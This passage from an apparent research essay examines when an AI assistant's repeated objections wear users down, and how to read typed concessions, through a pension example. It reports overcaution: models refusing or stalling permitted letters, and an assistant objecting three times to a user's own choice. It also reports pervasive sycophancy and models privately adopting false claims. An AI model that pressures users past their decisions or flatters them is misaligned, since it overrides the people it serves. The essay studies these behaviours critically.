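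The online results are the most relevant to a typed conversation. No examiner was present, and the pressure came from a few words on a screen, yet people still changed about two to five answers. The German students gave in less than people tested face to face. Hein and colleagues suggest this was because the students could reread the story before the questions began, and because the screen showed options such as "I do not know" beside the suggested answers. The second explanation fits the fundraising experiment, in which fewer people donated once they had a box to tick. The samples differ in country, language and age, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from the format.

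The scale's items are not very consistent with one another. On a measure of consistency that runs up to 1, the German online version scored 0.43 for first-round Yield and 0.66 for Shift, against 0.77 and 0.67 for Gudjonsson's original. *The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale (GSS)* reports two small studies. In one, 40 people's scores were only modestly stable when they took the test again. In the other, of 53 people, Yield correlated weakly with giving in to leading questions about a set of slides. A single person's score is therefore a poor guide to how they will behave elsewhere, even if the averages are informative.

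Some critics would drop Shift and keep only Yield, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia and so a weak source. The same article reports that people with intellectual disabilities are less suggestible when questioned about events that matter to them than about a made-up story. This could mean that people hold on to plans for their own savings more firmly than to their memory of a stolen handbag.

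A more basic objection is that changing an answer can be sensible. The examiner knows the story, so when the examiner tells someone she made errors, she has evidence that she did, and she is right to reconsider if the examiner is honest. Changing an answer for this reason would be informational influence. But when researchers asked people afterwards where each detail had come from, they found that people had come to believe some of the details they accepted in the first round, while most of their changes after the feedback were compliance with the examiner. Shift, the score for those changes, also depended on whether the feedback was negative or neutral, but not on whether the questions were leading.

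This suggests that the wording of an assistant's second objection matters. If the assistant says "I don't think you've dealt with my concern", it tells the user that her answer failed. It could instead say "I left out that the whole sum may be taxed in one year", which gives her a fact without treating her first answer as an error.

### Answers that the interviewer produces

When someone gives way under repeated questions, the cause may be the questioning rather than a pliable character. Psychologists long described people with learning disabilities as having an "acquiescence bias" that made their answers unreliable. Rapley and Antaki (1996), in *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, analysed interviews meant to assess such people's quality of life and concluded that the bias was probably a product of the interviews.

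The interviewers reworded their questions and kept pressing until they got an answer that seemed plausible and acceptable. Suppose an interviewer asks a man whether he likes where he lives, and he says no. The interviewer then asks whether he doesn't like it at all or whether it is mostly all right, and he says it is all right. A scorer could mark him as acquiescent because he contradicted himself and ended on the agreeable answer. But the follow-up implied that his "no" was unacceptable, and he may have been trying to help the interviewer get an acceptable answer.

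Rapley and Antaki found no single motive behind the agreements and inconsistencies in their interviews. They also found "anti-acquiescence", in which people resisted pressure to change their answers. Their analysis of selected conversations cannot show how often interviewers produce a yes in this way, but it shows that a yes need not reflect a trait of the person who says it.

More than one set of interviewers has used these practices. Antaki, Young and Finlay (2002), in *Shaping clients' answers*, studied tapes of five interviews in which care staff without interview training gave their clients a 42-item questionnaire. The staff departed from neutrality in several of the same ways as interviewers in earlier recordings. *Measuring and reducing acquiescence in vocational profiling procedures*, on interviews with first-time job-seekers, also attributes acquiescence partly to the interviewer's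 dominance and to the wording and order of questions. It aims to reduce acquiescence by changing how job coaches ask questions.

Repeating a question can also bring out useful information. Guidance for police officers who interview children advises against it, because a child may take the repetition to mean that the first answer was wrong. Still, in 95 police interviews with children aged 4 to 11 who alleged abuse, repeats made up about a quarter of all questions. The children's responses to repeated questions changed three times in four, and about a fifth of all these responses added to what the child had already said. An interviewer who never repeated a question would have missed those additions, but an interviewer cannot tell from the change alone whether the new answer is truer.

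The woman in the pension transcript refused twice before she gave way, which is closer to "anti-acquiescence" than to the trait of acquiescence. A judge who reads the transcript could readily conclude that she is easily led, but it records how she behaved after three objections from this assistant. With a different assistant that stopped after one objection, she would have appeared sure of her decision.

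### Questioning only the people who refuse

Medicine has a related problem with repeated testing. In law and ethics, a patient may refuse treatment if she has the capacity to decide, which means roughly that she can understand and retain the relevant information and use it to make a free choice. In principle, doctors should apply the same standard whether a patient accepts or refuses treatment. But *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, a paper on patients in acute medical wards, notes that busy doctors often presume capacity unless a patient refuses treatment or shows obvious signs of cognitive failure or mental disorder.

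Critics object that this practice treats agreement with the doctor as a sign of competence. Doctors treat without an assessment any confused patient who agrees, but a clear-headed patient who refuses has to show that she is competent. If she changes her mind and agrees during the assessment, nobody assesses her again.

*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* allows that the practice may be the best policy available, since it is hard to assess a patient's capacity before she faces a specific choice. Refusing may also have graver consequences than consenting to something the doctor thinks will help. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* observes that doctors may in practice apply a different threshold to refusal than to consent. It also notes that overriding a refusal can do more harm than respecting it, and reports that doctors respected the refusal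 in every case it examined.

*‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* argues that disagreeing with a medical opinion is not evidence that a patient fails to appreciate the facts, particularly in psychiatry, where diagnoses are often controversial. Failure to understand or retain information is better evidence. In a study the paper cites, 60 per cent of the recently admitted psychiatric inpatients whom researchers judged to lack capacity either clearly did not understand why doctors proposed the treatment and what it would involve, or could not retain the information.

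An assistant can be one-sided in the same way. The pension assistant challenged the woman's plan to take the savings out. It might have said nothing if she had decided to leave them where they were, even though she could have been doing that only because her husband told her to. If a challenge is meant to find out whether a choice is her own, the assistant has the same reason to challenge either choice.

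Some current language models resist more in one direction than in the other. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex. Depending on the run, the executive defended the removal, wavered, or came to regret it. He then reversed himself. If he had defended the removal or wavered, he asked for a letter offering to bring Alex back. If he had come to regret it, he asked for a letter announcing that Alex would never return.

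Kimi K2.6 wrote the offer in 8 of 15 runs after the steady defence and in 4 of 15 after the wavering, but it wrote the announcement in 14 of 15. The corresponding counts for GLM-5 were 10, 9 and 15. Both models wrote the letter shutting Alex out more often than the one letting Alex back in. Not every model showed this difference. GPT-5.5 wrote every letter, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted in both directions, mostly by withholding the letter until the executive explained or reconsidered. In a new conversation with no history, the five models that Yang could still test wrote all 130 letters.

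Kimi's results also suggest that it pressed hardest when the user seemed least sure. It refused outright in 40 per cent of runs after the steady defence, but in 67 per cent after the user wavered. A wavering user may have the most to gain from hearing another reason, but she is probably also the easiest to wear down.

### What experiments with assistants have measured

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied how many times an assistant repeats an objection to the same person. The closest is another part of Yang's study, in which 360 people each dealt with an assistant that objected once or not at all. Participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up and wrote a letter with the assistant urging others to invest. In the story, the lead investor then withdrew $6,000, and the participants decided to withdraw too and told the assistant to draft a cancellation letter.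 The assistant's replies were scripted, so everyone in a group got the same response.

When the assistant wrote the letter without objecting, 88 per cent of participants sent it. When it questioned the decision before writing, between 47 and 60 per cent sent the letter, depending on how it objected. Quoting participants' own earlier reasons back to them made no detectable difference. The assistant wrote the letter at once for anyone who insisted, so it never objected twice.

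Participants also said at the end whether they wanted to cancel the investment or only suspend it until more funding came. Between 57 and 65 per cent of those whose assistant had objected now preferred to suspend, but so did 43 per cent of those whose assistant had done as they asked. About two-thirds or more of the changes of mind after an objection would therefore probably have happened anyway. Without this comparison group, a designer would have credited all of them to the objection.

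The objections cut the share of letters sent by 29 to 42 percentage points but raised the share of people who preferred to suspend by only 13 to 21 points, so they changed what people did more than what people wanted. Some people who held the letter back may have wanted time to think, which can be a good result. Others may have found it easier to let the matter drop. The study did not record their reasons, and because the money was imaginary, nobody lost anything by dropping it.

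Asking permission did not prevent the effect. In one group, the assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead, and 61 per cent sent the letter. Of the 24 who went straight ahead, 42 per cent later preferred to suspend, about the same as in the group with no objection. Of the 37 who chose to listen, 68 per cent later preferred to suspend. People already in doubt were probably more likely to want to listen, so the difference may not come from what they heard.

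One experiment suggests that conversation may influence people less when their decision costs them money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. However, the advisers were discussing a choice with participants, not objecting to one they had already made.

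Other experiments let the AI argue at length but do not separate the effect of its first argument from that of later ones. Jones and colleagues asked for a new answer only at the end of each conversation. Lee and Lee recorded opinions after each of four rounds but did not vary how often an agent repeated itself. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes closer, with participants exchanging up to ten messages each and reporting their support for a proposition after every message they received. This design can show in which round a person's opinion shifts, but an experiment would also have to control what the assistant says in that round to show whether repetition or a new reason caused the shift.

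### A worked example

Until someone runs that experiment, a simple model can show what to expect from repeating a challenge. Its numbers are invented.

Suppose an assistant objects to the plans of 100 users. Forty have plans that a good reason should change, and the other 60 have sound plans. The first challenge gives the good reason and persuades half of the 40. Every challenge, including the first, also makes 8 per cent of those still holding out in each group give in from pressure alone.

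The first challenge persuades 20 of the 40 people who should change. Pressure moves 1.6 of the other 20, along with 4.8 of the 60 who should not change. Of these 26.4 concessions, 21.6 (82 per cent) come from the group that should change, which a designer could find somewhat reassuring.

Of the 73.6 people still holding out, 18.4 should change and 55.2 should not, so the share who should change has fallen from 40 per cent to 25 per cent. If the assistant now repeats the same reason, it persuades nobody new, because everyone that reason could persuade has already conceded. Any further concessions come from pressure, which moves both groups at the same rate. Exactly 25 per cent of the concessions in rounds two to five therefore come from people who should change, the same share as if the assistant had picked hold-outs at random.

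Alternatively, the assistant could give a new reason in each later round. The table compares the two approaches, in people per 100, assuming that each new reason persuades 10 per cent of those who still ought to change.

| | First challenge | Rounds 2 to 5, same reason | Rounds 2 to 5, new reason each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded by a good reason | 20.0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Should change, but gave in from pressure | 1.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
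| Had a sound choice and gave in from pressure | 4.8 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| All concessions | 26.4 | 20.9 | 25.4 |
| Share from the group that should change | 82% | 25% | 38% |

With new reasons, 38 per cent of late concessions come from people who were right to concede, up from 25 per cent, so most still come from people who should have kept their choice. In both versions, the proportion of the 60 users with a sound choice who give in rises from 8 per cent after one round to 34 per cent after five.

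The 25 per cent depends on how often the assistant is right to object, but not on the strength of the pressure. If each challenge made only 3 per cent of the hold-outs give in, the share would be the same, although only 14 per cent of users with a sound choice would have given in after five rounds. If only 10 of the 100 users held a choice that should change, that group would account for just 43 per cent of first-round concessions and about 5 per cent of later ones.

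The new reason also has to be strong. It must persuade at least 17 per cent of the people remaining in the group that should change for a second-round concession to be more likely than not to come from that group. It must persuade about 30 per cent of them for most people who concede in that round to have been persuaded. A reason that strong would usually have belonged in the first objection.

Real users will not all feel the same pressure. The most pliable probably give in first, so a smaller share of those who remain would give in to each later objection. But each new objection also makes users more likely to expect another, which makes a short yes more attractive, especially when it is hard to leave the conversation. The model also assumes that pressure works equally on users with good plans and users with poor ones. If people with poor plans defend them less firmly, repeated objections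 would identify them somewhat better than chance.

### When to object again

The model supports challenging a second time only when the assistant has new information or the user's reply shows that she missed or misunderstood the first objection. Otherwise, the assistant should help with what she asked.

The exception for misunderstanding should apply only when the assistant has some sign that this particular user misunderstood. Suppose that 30 of the 100 users skimmed past the first objection and it had no effect on them. For these 30, a repeat is in effect a first challenge, and 82 per cent of their concessions come from the group that should change, as before. If the assistant repeats itself to everyone who has not conceded, in case they missed it, the figure falls to 62 per cent. As the medical debate shows, a user's disagreement is not a sign that she misunderstood. "I've allowed for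 the tax" doesn't indicate whether she did, but "There's no tax on pensions once you're over 55" would be a sign of misunderstanding if her country has no such rule.

An assistant can follow the rule and still wear a user down, because language models can produce new reasons almost without end, and the tenth will hardly be worth hearing. The pension assistant followed the rule by giving a different reason each time. But the point about her brother, arguably the strongest of the three, came last, when her agreement was hardest to interpret. If the assistant had put all three reasons in one message, she would have had the same information and faced only one challenge. That message would have to be short, because people stop reading long ones.

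The rule may be too strict where a mistake would be severe and permanent. In the version of the model with new reasons, rounds two to five persuade 5.7 people who should change and push 15.7 out of a sound choice. Persisting would be worthwhile if leaving a bad choice in place did nearly three times as much harm as abandoning a sound one. Losing a whole pension at 58 might be that much worse than missing out on a share in a good bakery. But this argument depends on how often the assistant is right to object, and users who gave in without being persuaded may go ahead with the plan anyway.

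It also fails when the user's condition has changed, because someone who has since sobered up or slept may properly consider an old reason for the first time. The assistant then does better to wait and raise the point once on another day than to repeat it the same evening.

A user can also set the rule aside. Yang's collection of public reports from people who used AI assistants includes one from a programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture by himself. At the start he told the assistant not to write complete code for him. When he later asked for it anyway, the assistant refused and reminded him of the agreement, and he was delighted. The woman had asked only for help with a household budget. If she had begun by asking the assistant to argue with her whenever she talked about touching her pension, a third objection would have been part of the help she wanted.

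## Reading the reply

People tend to agree quickly and in plain words, and to disagree late and with a lot of padding. Someone judging whether a user meant her yes can therefore look at how she put it as well as what she said. The evidence comes from conversation analysis, a field that the sociologist Harvey Sacks and his colleagues founded in the 1960s to study recordings of ordinary talk, including pauses and half-finished words. Because that evidence is about speech, only part of it applies to typed chat.

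### Agreement and disagreement in speech

Sacks (1987), in *On the Preferences for Agreement and Contiguity in Sequences in Conversation*, observed that people often word a question to invite a particular answer. The other person usually gives that answer at once if she can, and delays her answer if she can't. A teaching handout, *Preference Text 1*, reprints one of his examples, in which someone asks, "Yuh comin' down early?" The other speaker starts with "Well", mentions having a lot to do, adds "I don't know", and only then says "probably won't be too early". The handout's commentary, *Preference Text 1 answer*, notes that she changes course mid-word to fit in the "probably".

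Pauses can reveal the answer too. Clift's *Saying 'yes' is not enough* transcribes a conversation in which someone asks for confirmation that chemotherapy will have no lasting effect on having children. After 2.2 seconds of silence, the questioner infers the bad news and says, "It will?" The reply is, "I'm afraid so."

In 1984, Anita Pomerantz sorted agreements with evaluative remarks by strength. A strong agreement goes further than the remark, as when one speaker calls the day beautiful and the other calls it gorgeous. A weak agreement is milder than the remark. In one of her recordings, someone describes a woman as "a fox", the other speaker replies, "Yeh, she's a pretty girl", and the first insists that she is gorgeous. Weak agreements often come just before a disagreement, as do openings such as "yeah, but". Ogden and Wright (2013), in *The Power of Language*, add that speakers tend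 to use a narrower vocal range for a weak agreement that leads into disagreement, and that people also use agreement to close a topic.

Analysts call the quick, plain response "preferred". *Preference* (Pillet-Shore, 2023) defines preference by how people time and design their actions when there are relevant alternatives, so the word doesn't refer to what anyone wants. A user may badly want to refuse and still soften her refusal with thanks.

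Agreement is the preferred response to a remark about something unrelated to either speaker, according to *Preference* (Pomerantz and Heritage, 2012), but when a speaker runs herself down, the preferred response is to disagree with her. *Assessment* (Kuettner, 2023) lists criticism as another exception and describes a debate about how strongly a remark of this kind calls for any response. An assistant's objection is about the user's own plan and may sound like criticism of her, so she may feel less pressure to agree quickly than she would in a chat about the weather. If she writes "I'm probably being silly about this", she may be hoping that the assistant will contradict her, so it should be slow to count the remark as a concession.

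Timing is also a less reliable sign than single examples suggest. In 2015, Kobin Kendrick and Francisco Torreira measured the timing of 195 responses in recorded telephone calls, such as acceptances and refusals of invitations. The most common timings of acceptances and refusals did not differ systematically. Refusals were clearly overrepresented only after gaps of 0.7 seconds or more. The differences became clearer when the researchers also considered whether the speaker had qualified the answer, which is encouraging for someone who can only read the reply.

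### What survives typing

Tone does not come across well in writing. In one of the experiments behind *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), as Vickers describes it, 30 pairs of students sent each other statements, half of them sarcastic. People who heard a recorded voice message could tell which were which 73 per cent of the time. People who read an e-mail managed 56 per cent, no better than chance, although the senders had expected to get their meaning across much better. Knowing the writer may not help. *You're Joking*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports three studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger in which people judged the emotional tone of e-mails badly, even when a friend had written them.

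Typed replies also hide hesitation. Listeners could hear Sacks's speaker soften her answer as she gave it, but a user can type "no", delete it and send "I suppose". Someone speaking might also say "I suppose", pause and then add a "but", whereas in a chat the assistant answers as soon as the user sends "I suppose", and the user may never add the "but".

Four things remain for a judge to read:

- the wording, including who or what the sentence is about;
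- the length, compared with her earlier messages;
- whether she takes up the reason the assistant gave;
- whether her later requests fit the choice she has apparently made.

The reply time that the system logs is a poor substitute for the missing pause. A quick yes on the telephone usually signals real agreement, but a quick yes to a long typed objection may mean that she did not read it. A slow yes may come from reluctance, careful thought, a small keyboard, a translation tool or an interruption.

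Response time is most useful as a check on whether she could have read the message. In a 2019 review of 190 studies, Marc Brysbaert estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 120-word objection takes half a minute to read, so a yes after five seconds suggests that she skimmed it. But if the message appeared as the assistant generated it, she may have read most of it before timing began. For any other purpose, her response time should be compared only with her own usual pace, allowing for the length of what she typed.

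### Five replies to the third objection

Suppose that the woman with the pension had answered the point about her brother in one of five ways.

**"Fine."** This shows little except that she wants to move on. It fits all four readings of her agreement, and it may not be agreement, since people also write "fine" to mean "noted". The full stop makes it look less sincere. In a 2016 experiment by Danielle Gunraj, Celia Klin and colleagues, 126 students rated one-word text replies as less sincere when they ended in a full stop, though not when the same replies appeared as handwritten notes. But the students were rating how a message came across, and a writer of 58 may simply punctuate her sentences. The drop in length is better evidence, because she answered the first two objections with a reason each and now gives none.

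**"Fine, you're probably right."** This sentence is about the assistant and mentions neither the bakery nor the brother. It gives some support to deference because it resembles the Deferential Wife's "I'm sure he's thought it through" in this way. It is also weaker than a plain "you're right", and Pomerantz's speakers often agreed weakly before disagreeing. But "probably" could equally be an honest estimate from someone who is about 70 per cent persuaded. A model acting as judge may be too quick to conclude that she is being polite. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts found that a model handled open signs of politeness such as "thank you" well, but read too much politeness into hedges such as "I think" and "maybe".

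**"Yeah, I suppose. It's just that he's counting on me."** She objects in the second sentence, so she has not conceded, and a judge who stops reading at "suppose" will wrongly record that she has. The second sentence is also more useful because it gives a reason for the plan that she had not mentioned before. It leaves open whether she wants to help her brother or feels that she isn't allowed to refuse him, which is the doubt that justified challenging her.

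**"You're right, if I lost the money I could lose my brother too."** She has taken in the objection, so inattention is unlikely. But she has only repeated it, which takes little effort, and she has not said what she will do. People can accept an objection and keep the plan because they think the risk is worth taking. The instructions for coding acceptance in *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a persuasion benchmark, rule out inferring a change of position from a more agreeable tone. They also do not count agreement on a related precaution, or a statement by both speakers that they agree, as acceptance of the main point.

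**"I hadn't thought about that. He still isn't speaking to our cousin over the money for a van, and I couldn't face another Christmas like it. I'll offer to do his accounts instead."** The assistant did not know about the cousin or the van. She has connected the objection to something she already cares about, which is what Kelman meant by internalisation, and she has changed her plan. Of the five replies, this is by far the best evidence that the objection persuaded her.

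Even this reply does not show that the new view will last. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* sorted people by how their stated beliefs moved during conversations with a persuasive model. In one group, of 44 people, beliefs barely moved. In the other, of 40, they moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back before the conversation ended. A method that looks for groups tends to find some, so the split may be exaggerated, but the drift is a reason for caution. A judge who reads only the enthusiastic message may be seeing the user's opinion when it has moved furthest. The reply also does not show that she is right, since the bakery might have done well and the brother might have taken a loss better than the cousin did.

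Whichever reply she sends, her next requests are a further check on whether she agrees. If she asks the assistant to take the bakery out of the budget, she is acting on her yes. If she asks what she could live on once the pension savings are gone, her yes hasn't changed her plans. But the assistant sees any request made in the same chat, so a user who is complying to keep the peace might adjust those too.

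### Silence and dropped topics

She could also have ignored the third objection and asked whether her gas bill looked high. In *Conversational Pressure* (2020), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg gives an account of what such a silence means. On his view, someone who addresses you gives you a reason to pay attention, and someone who tells you something is entitled to expect you to assess them fairly as a source. Participants in a cooperative conversation can also expect that anyone who rejects a statement will give some sign of it. Goldberg calls this norm "no silent rejection". Without it, a speaker would keep building on a claim that the hearer had privately rejected.

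So silence gives the speaker some reason to suppose that the hearer has not rejected the claim. This reason is only a default, and it doesn't hold when something else, such as fear of answering back, explains the silence better.

Jennifer Lackey doubts that silence should count as acceptance by default, because people keep quiet for many other reasons. In *The Duty to Object* (2020), she argues that whether a person ought to object depends partly on their social status and on what others in the conversation do. If she is right, silence is the weakest evidence of acceptance when it comes from people who feel least entitled to speak. Alessandra Tanesini goes further and argues that silence can itself express dissent, as when someone pointedly declines to reply.

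Much of this disagreement depends on how often people who reject a claim say so, and that varies with the setting. A colleague who disagrees in a meeting has reason to stop the others from acting on a mistake, while a user who ignores a remark in a chat about a budget offends nobody. The woman had also explicitly rejected two objections to the same plan, and Goldberg's norm doesn't seem to require her to do so a third time. His default is therefore weak here, and the assistant should treat a dropped topic as unanswered.

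A user may also accept a claim without saying so. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), groups of AI agents held discussions in which three members pushed a false claim. After meeting the claim, the other agents endorsed it in 19.7 per cent of their turns, but when the researchers asked them privately at the same points, they gave the false answer 51.6 per cent of the time. Some of the agents that gave the false answer privately had hedged or even rejected the claim in the group. These agents were language models, and the cause of their behaviour may not apply to people. Still, most of us have argued against a point and later accepted it without saying so, and a user who changes the subject may be doing the same.

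### What the assistant did just before

Rapley and Antaki found in their interviews that a reply is partly a product of the message it answers. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied the assistant's side of spoken conversations. They recruited 616 people. Most talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The model was either instructed to defend one of the two sides or given no stance. A control group recorded their own views without talking to it.

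Compared with the control group, opinions moved about one point on a scale from 0 to 10 when the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and 0.4 points when it argued that feminism had gone too far. When the model had no assigned stance, opinions still moved 0.4 points towards "not far enough".

Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then coded the transcripts for six techniques, including praise, hedging and changing the subject, and for whether GPT-4o engaged with the user's reasons. It also coded sycophancy, which here means flattering or softening so much that the user's view goes unchallenged. On 19 transcripts that the researchers had set aside as a test, its codes matched the hand coding 92.1 per cent of the time on average.

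That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o praised the user in at least 94 per cent of conversations, so a judge that always marked praise as present would have scored well on that item. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a stricter method to test whether models can predict if a reply changed the mind of the person it answered. It scores the models against that person's own verdict, corrects for chance agreement, and reports false alarms separately from correct detections. The 92.1 per cent also concerns what the AI did in the conversation, so it doesn't show how well a model can read the user's replies.

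Sycophancy appeared in 87 to 98 per cent of conversations, depending on the group. Users who encountered it felt more aligned with the model, enjoyed the conversation more and found the model more persuasive, but their opinions did not move further. The comparison is rough because only about one conversation in ten was free of sycophancy. The margin of error is about half a point either way, so the study could have missed an effect as large as that of the "too far" arguments. Jones and colleagues did find that models which opened with praise won more disagreements, but neither study assigned flattery at random.

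Users also found the model about equally persuasive whichever side it took, even though one side shifted their opinions more than the other. A user who writes "that's a really good point" may therefore just be enjoying the conversation, so the remark is weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

The engagement coding is also useful to a judge. When the model defended the "too far" position, it addressed the reasons of 92 per cent of the users who agreed with it, but of only about 25 per cent of those who did not. The pension assistant similarly met each of the woman's reasons with a new objection. By the third, she had some grounds to think that giving reasons made no difference, which could explain why she stopped.

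### How accurately anyone can tell

Nobody seems to have measured how well people or models detect reluctant agreement in text. The closest measurements are of writing that the author does not believe, and of misunderstandings that neither side has noticed.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue in writing for given statements and to report whether they believed them. None of the usual supposed signs of deception, such as fewer words, more hedging, vaguer language and fewer uses of "I", had more than a negligible connection with whether the writers believed what they wrote. Several kinds of model performed near chance on these texts, though some had done well on older collections of deceptive texts. Large language models labelled most of the texts truthful, but leaned towards labelling them deceptive when prompted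 to reason step by step, so whether a model labels a text deceptive may depend as much on its instructions as on the text.

People also tend to believe what they read. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011) had three people judge 160 hotel reviews, half of them fake. One judge called fewer than 12 per cent of the reviews fake, caught about one fake in five, and was right 56.9 per cent of the time overall.

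Reluctant agreement may be easier to spot than either of these, because the user may not be hiding her reluctance and may even want it to show. But a reply like "Fine, you're probably right" gives the reader only four words to judge, while a hotel review gives a whole paragraph.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, studied conversations that end in agreement although the speakers have understood different things. In their example, an engineer agrees to learn "Torch" and spends a week on the wrong version of the software. They generated 300 test dialogues with hidden disagreements and asked models to find them. When the models only read the transcript, about two-thirds of the disagreements listed by the best model were not real, and it missed about two-thirds of the real ones. All nine models did better when they wrote multiple-choice questions for the speakers, played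 by another model, to answer separately. The best then found 58 per cent of the hidden disagreements, though more than half of its questions still revealed nothing useful.

These dialogues were deliberately hard, because the generator was told never to let the speakers argue about the difference. Someone who gives in knows that she disagrees and is more likely to show some sign of it. Even so, the gap between reading and asking suggests that it is better to settle a doubtful reply by asking a question than by reading it more closely.

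### Common misreadings

Much of the evidence on how people agree comes from English, and norms of politeness and timing differ elsewhere. In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. Confirming answers came faster than disconfirming ones in most languages, but the average gap before an answer ranged from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. Wording also varies. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars said "I" less often in individualistic cultures and more often in collectivist ones, and they warn that a cue to deceit in one population may be ordinary politeness in another. A user who considers it rude to contradict a helpful adviser may write a warm, full agreement that she does not mean, and the judge will find nothing wrong with it.

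Designers risk making the opposite mistake with people writing in a second language. According to the same review, these people tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts, which can look deceptive when they are true. "You are right" may be all that a convinced user can comfortably write. Restating the objection and adding a story about a cousin takes a command of English that such a user may lack, so a designer who rewards the fifth reply will systematically doubt these users. Letting them answer in their own language would help.

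Some people are also just brief. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) includes the example of a man complaining about a former friend. A model took his vague account as a hint of evasion and wrongly judged him deceptive. A short reply should also count for little, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that half of 100 people who concede are convinced, and that 50 per cent of the convinced and 80 per cent of the unconvinced reply in a few words. Then 40 of the 65 short replies come from unconvinced people, so a short reply should raise a judge's estimate that the user is unconvinced only from 50 to 62 per cent. If the user has written in fragments all evening, another short reply should not change the estimate at all.

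After taking all this advice to heart, an assistant might make one last misreading and treat every yes it finds inconvenient as a capitulation. Suppose the woman returns the next day and writes, "I've talked it over with my brother and he's right, I'm going ahead." The assistant might suspect that he has worn her down, and it could be correct. But she wrote much the same thing to the assistant the night before. Both times she said an adviser was right and gave no reason, so if the assistant doubts the second yes, it has the same grounds for doubting the first.

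## Confirming an agreement without adding pressure

An assistant cannot rely on "Fine, you're probably right" as agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), where AI models negotiate with one another, the model acting as judge has instructions not to count a deal if one side gave in with an unwilling "fine, whatever". That rule settles how to score such a reply, but an assistant that has to keep helping the user still needs to know what they want.

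Any question the assistant asks to confirm an agreement is one more request. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers when a user only asked "Are you sure?". People may react differently, but Gudjonsson's subjects also changed answers when the examiner told them to try again. A useful check therefore makes it easier to withdraw the agreement than it was to resist the assistant's last objection. The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding.

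### Offering help whatever she answers

A user may agree to leave her pension alone, rather than put the money into a bakery, only so that the assistant will finish her budget. The assistant can remove that reason by saying, "I'll finish the budget either way, whether you leave the pension alone or put the money in the bakery." She doesn't have to reply. If she then returns to the bakery plan, she probably agreed only to get the budget finished. If she sticks with leaving the pension alone, that explanation becomes less likely, but she may still be deferring to the assistant or being polite.

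There seems to be no experiment on this with an AI assistant, and the results of the closest studies are mixed. The tick box on the fundraisers' flyer reduced giving, but most students who heard that they could keep their phones still handed them over. Perhaps the box reduced giving because it let people decline without facing anyone, while the students still had to refuse in person. If so, it would help to act on the promise before she answers. For example, the assistant could finish the next part of the budget and only then mention the pension.

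The check fails if she does not believe the offer, and three objections in a row have given her some reason to doubt it. The offer must also be true, so an assistant that would refuse to draft a letter to the pension provider should not tell her it will do either version.

### Putting both choices in equal terms

"Shall I keep your pension safe, or do you still want to put it into the bakery?" offers two choices, but "safe" and "still" show which the assistant prefers. It could instead ask, "Should the budget show the pension where it is, invested in the bakery, or undecided?" Someone who agreed out of politeness can then pick the bakery without contradicting anybody.

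An assistant that stops pushing may still persuade people who ought to change their minds. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested something close to this. In its first experiment, 1,290 American adults discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model, and rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Belief fell by 10.9 points when the model argued against the theory with evidence, and by 11.6 points when it had instructions to inform people and not to persuade them. It fell by only 3.8 points when the model tried to persuade them without evidence or reasoning. The evidence therefore accounted for most of the effect, and the intention to persuade added nothing detectable. However, the groups were so small that the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of at least six or seven points.

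The model that informed people still gave them only the case against their belief, so the experiment did not test an even-handed choice. Presenting the conversation as a debate, or warning people that the model would try to change their minds, also made no detectable difference. If framing matters this little, an evenly worded question cannot undo three objections to her plan. The assistant would also have to make the best case for it.

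Content delivered in a neutral tone can still be wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that opinions on UK policy moved further when a persuader made more checkable claims, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was wrong.

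### Asking for the reason in her own words

Doctors use a method called teach-back to check whether a patient has understood an explanation. The patient explains the treatment in her own words, and the doctor corrects any misunderstandings.

The usual alternative is to ask whether she has any questions. *An evaluation of the process of informed consent* surveyed clinical research staff, of whom 88 per cent said that they confirmed participants' understanding, mostly by asking whether there were any questions, and 35 per cent said that they used teach-back. Staff may overstate how often they check, because an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent discussions found no confirmation of understanding in nearly 83 per cent. Inviting questions is also a weak check, since people who have misunderstood something may not know it. In another study, 40 per cent of research participants did not feel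 able to ask questions. An assistant that ends its objection with "Does that make sense?" will have the same problems.

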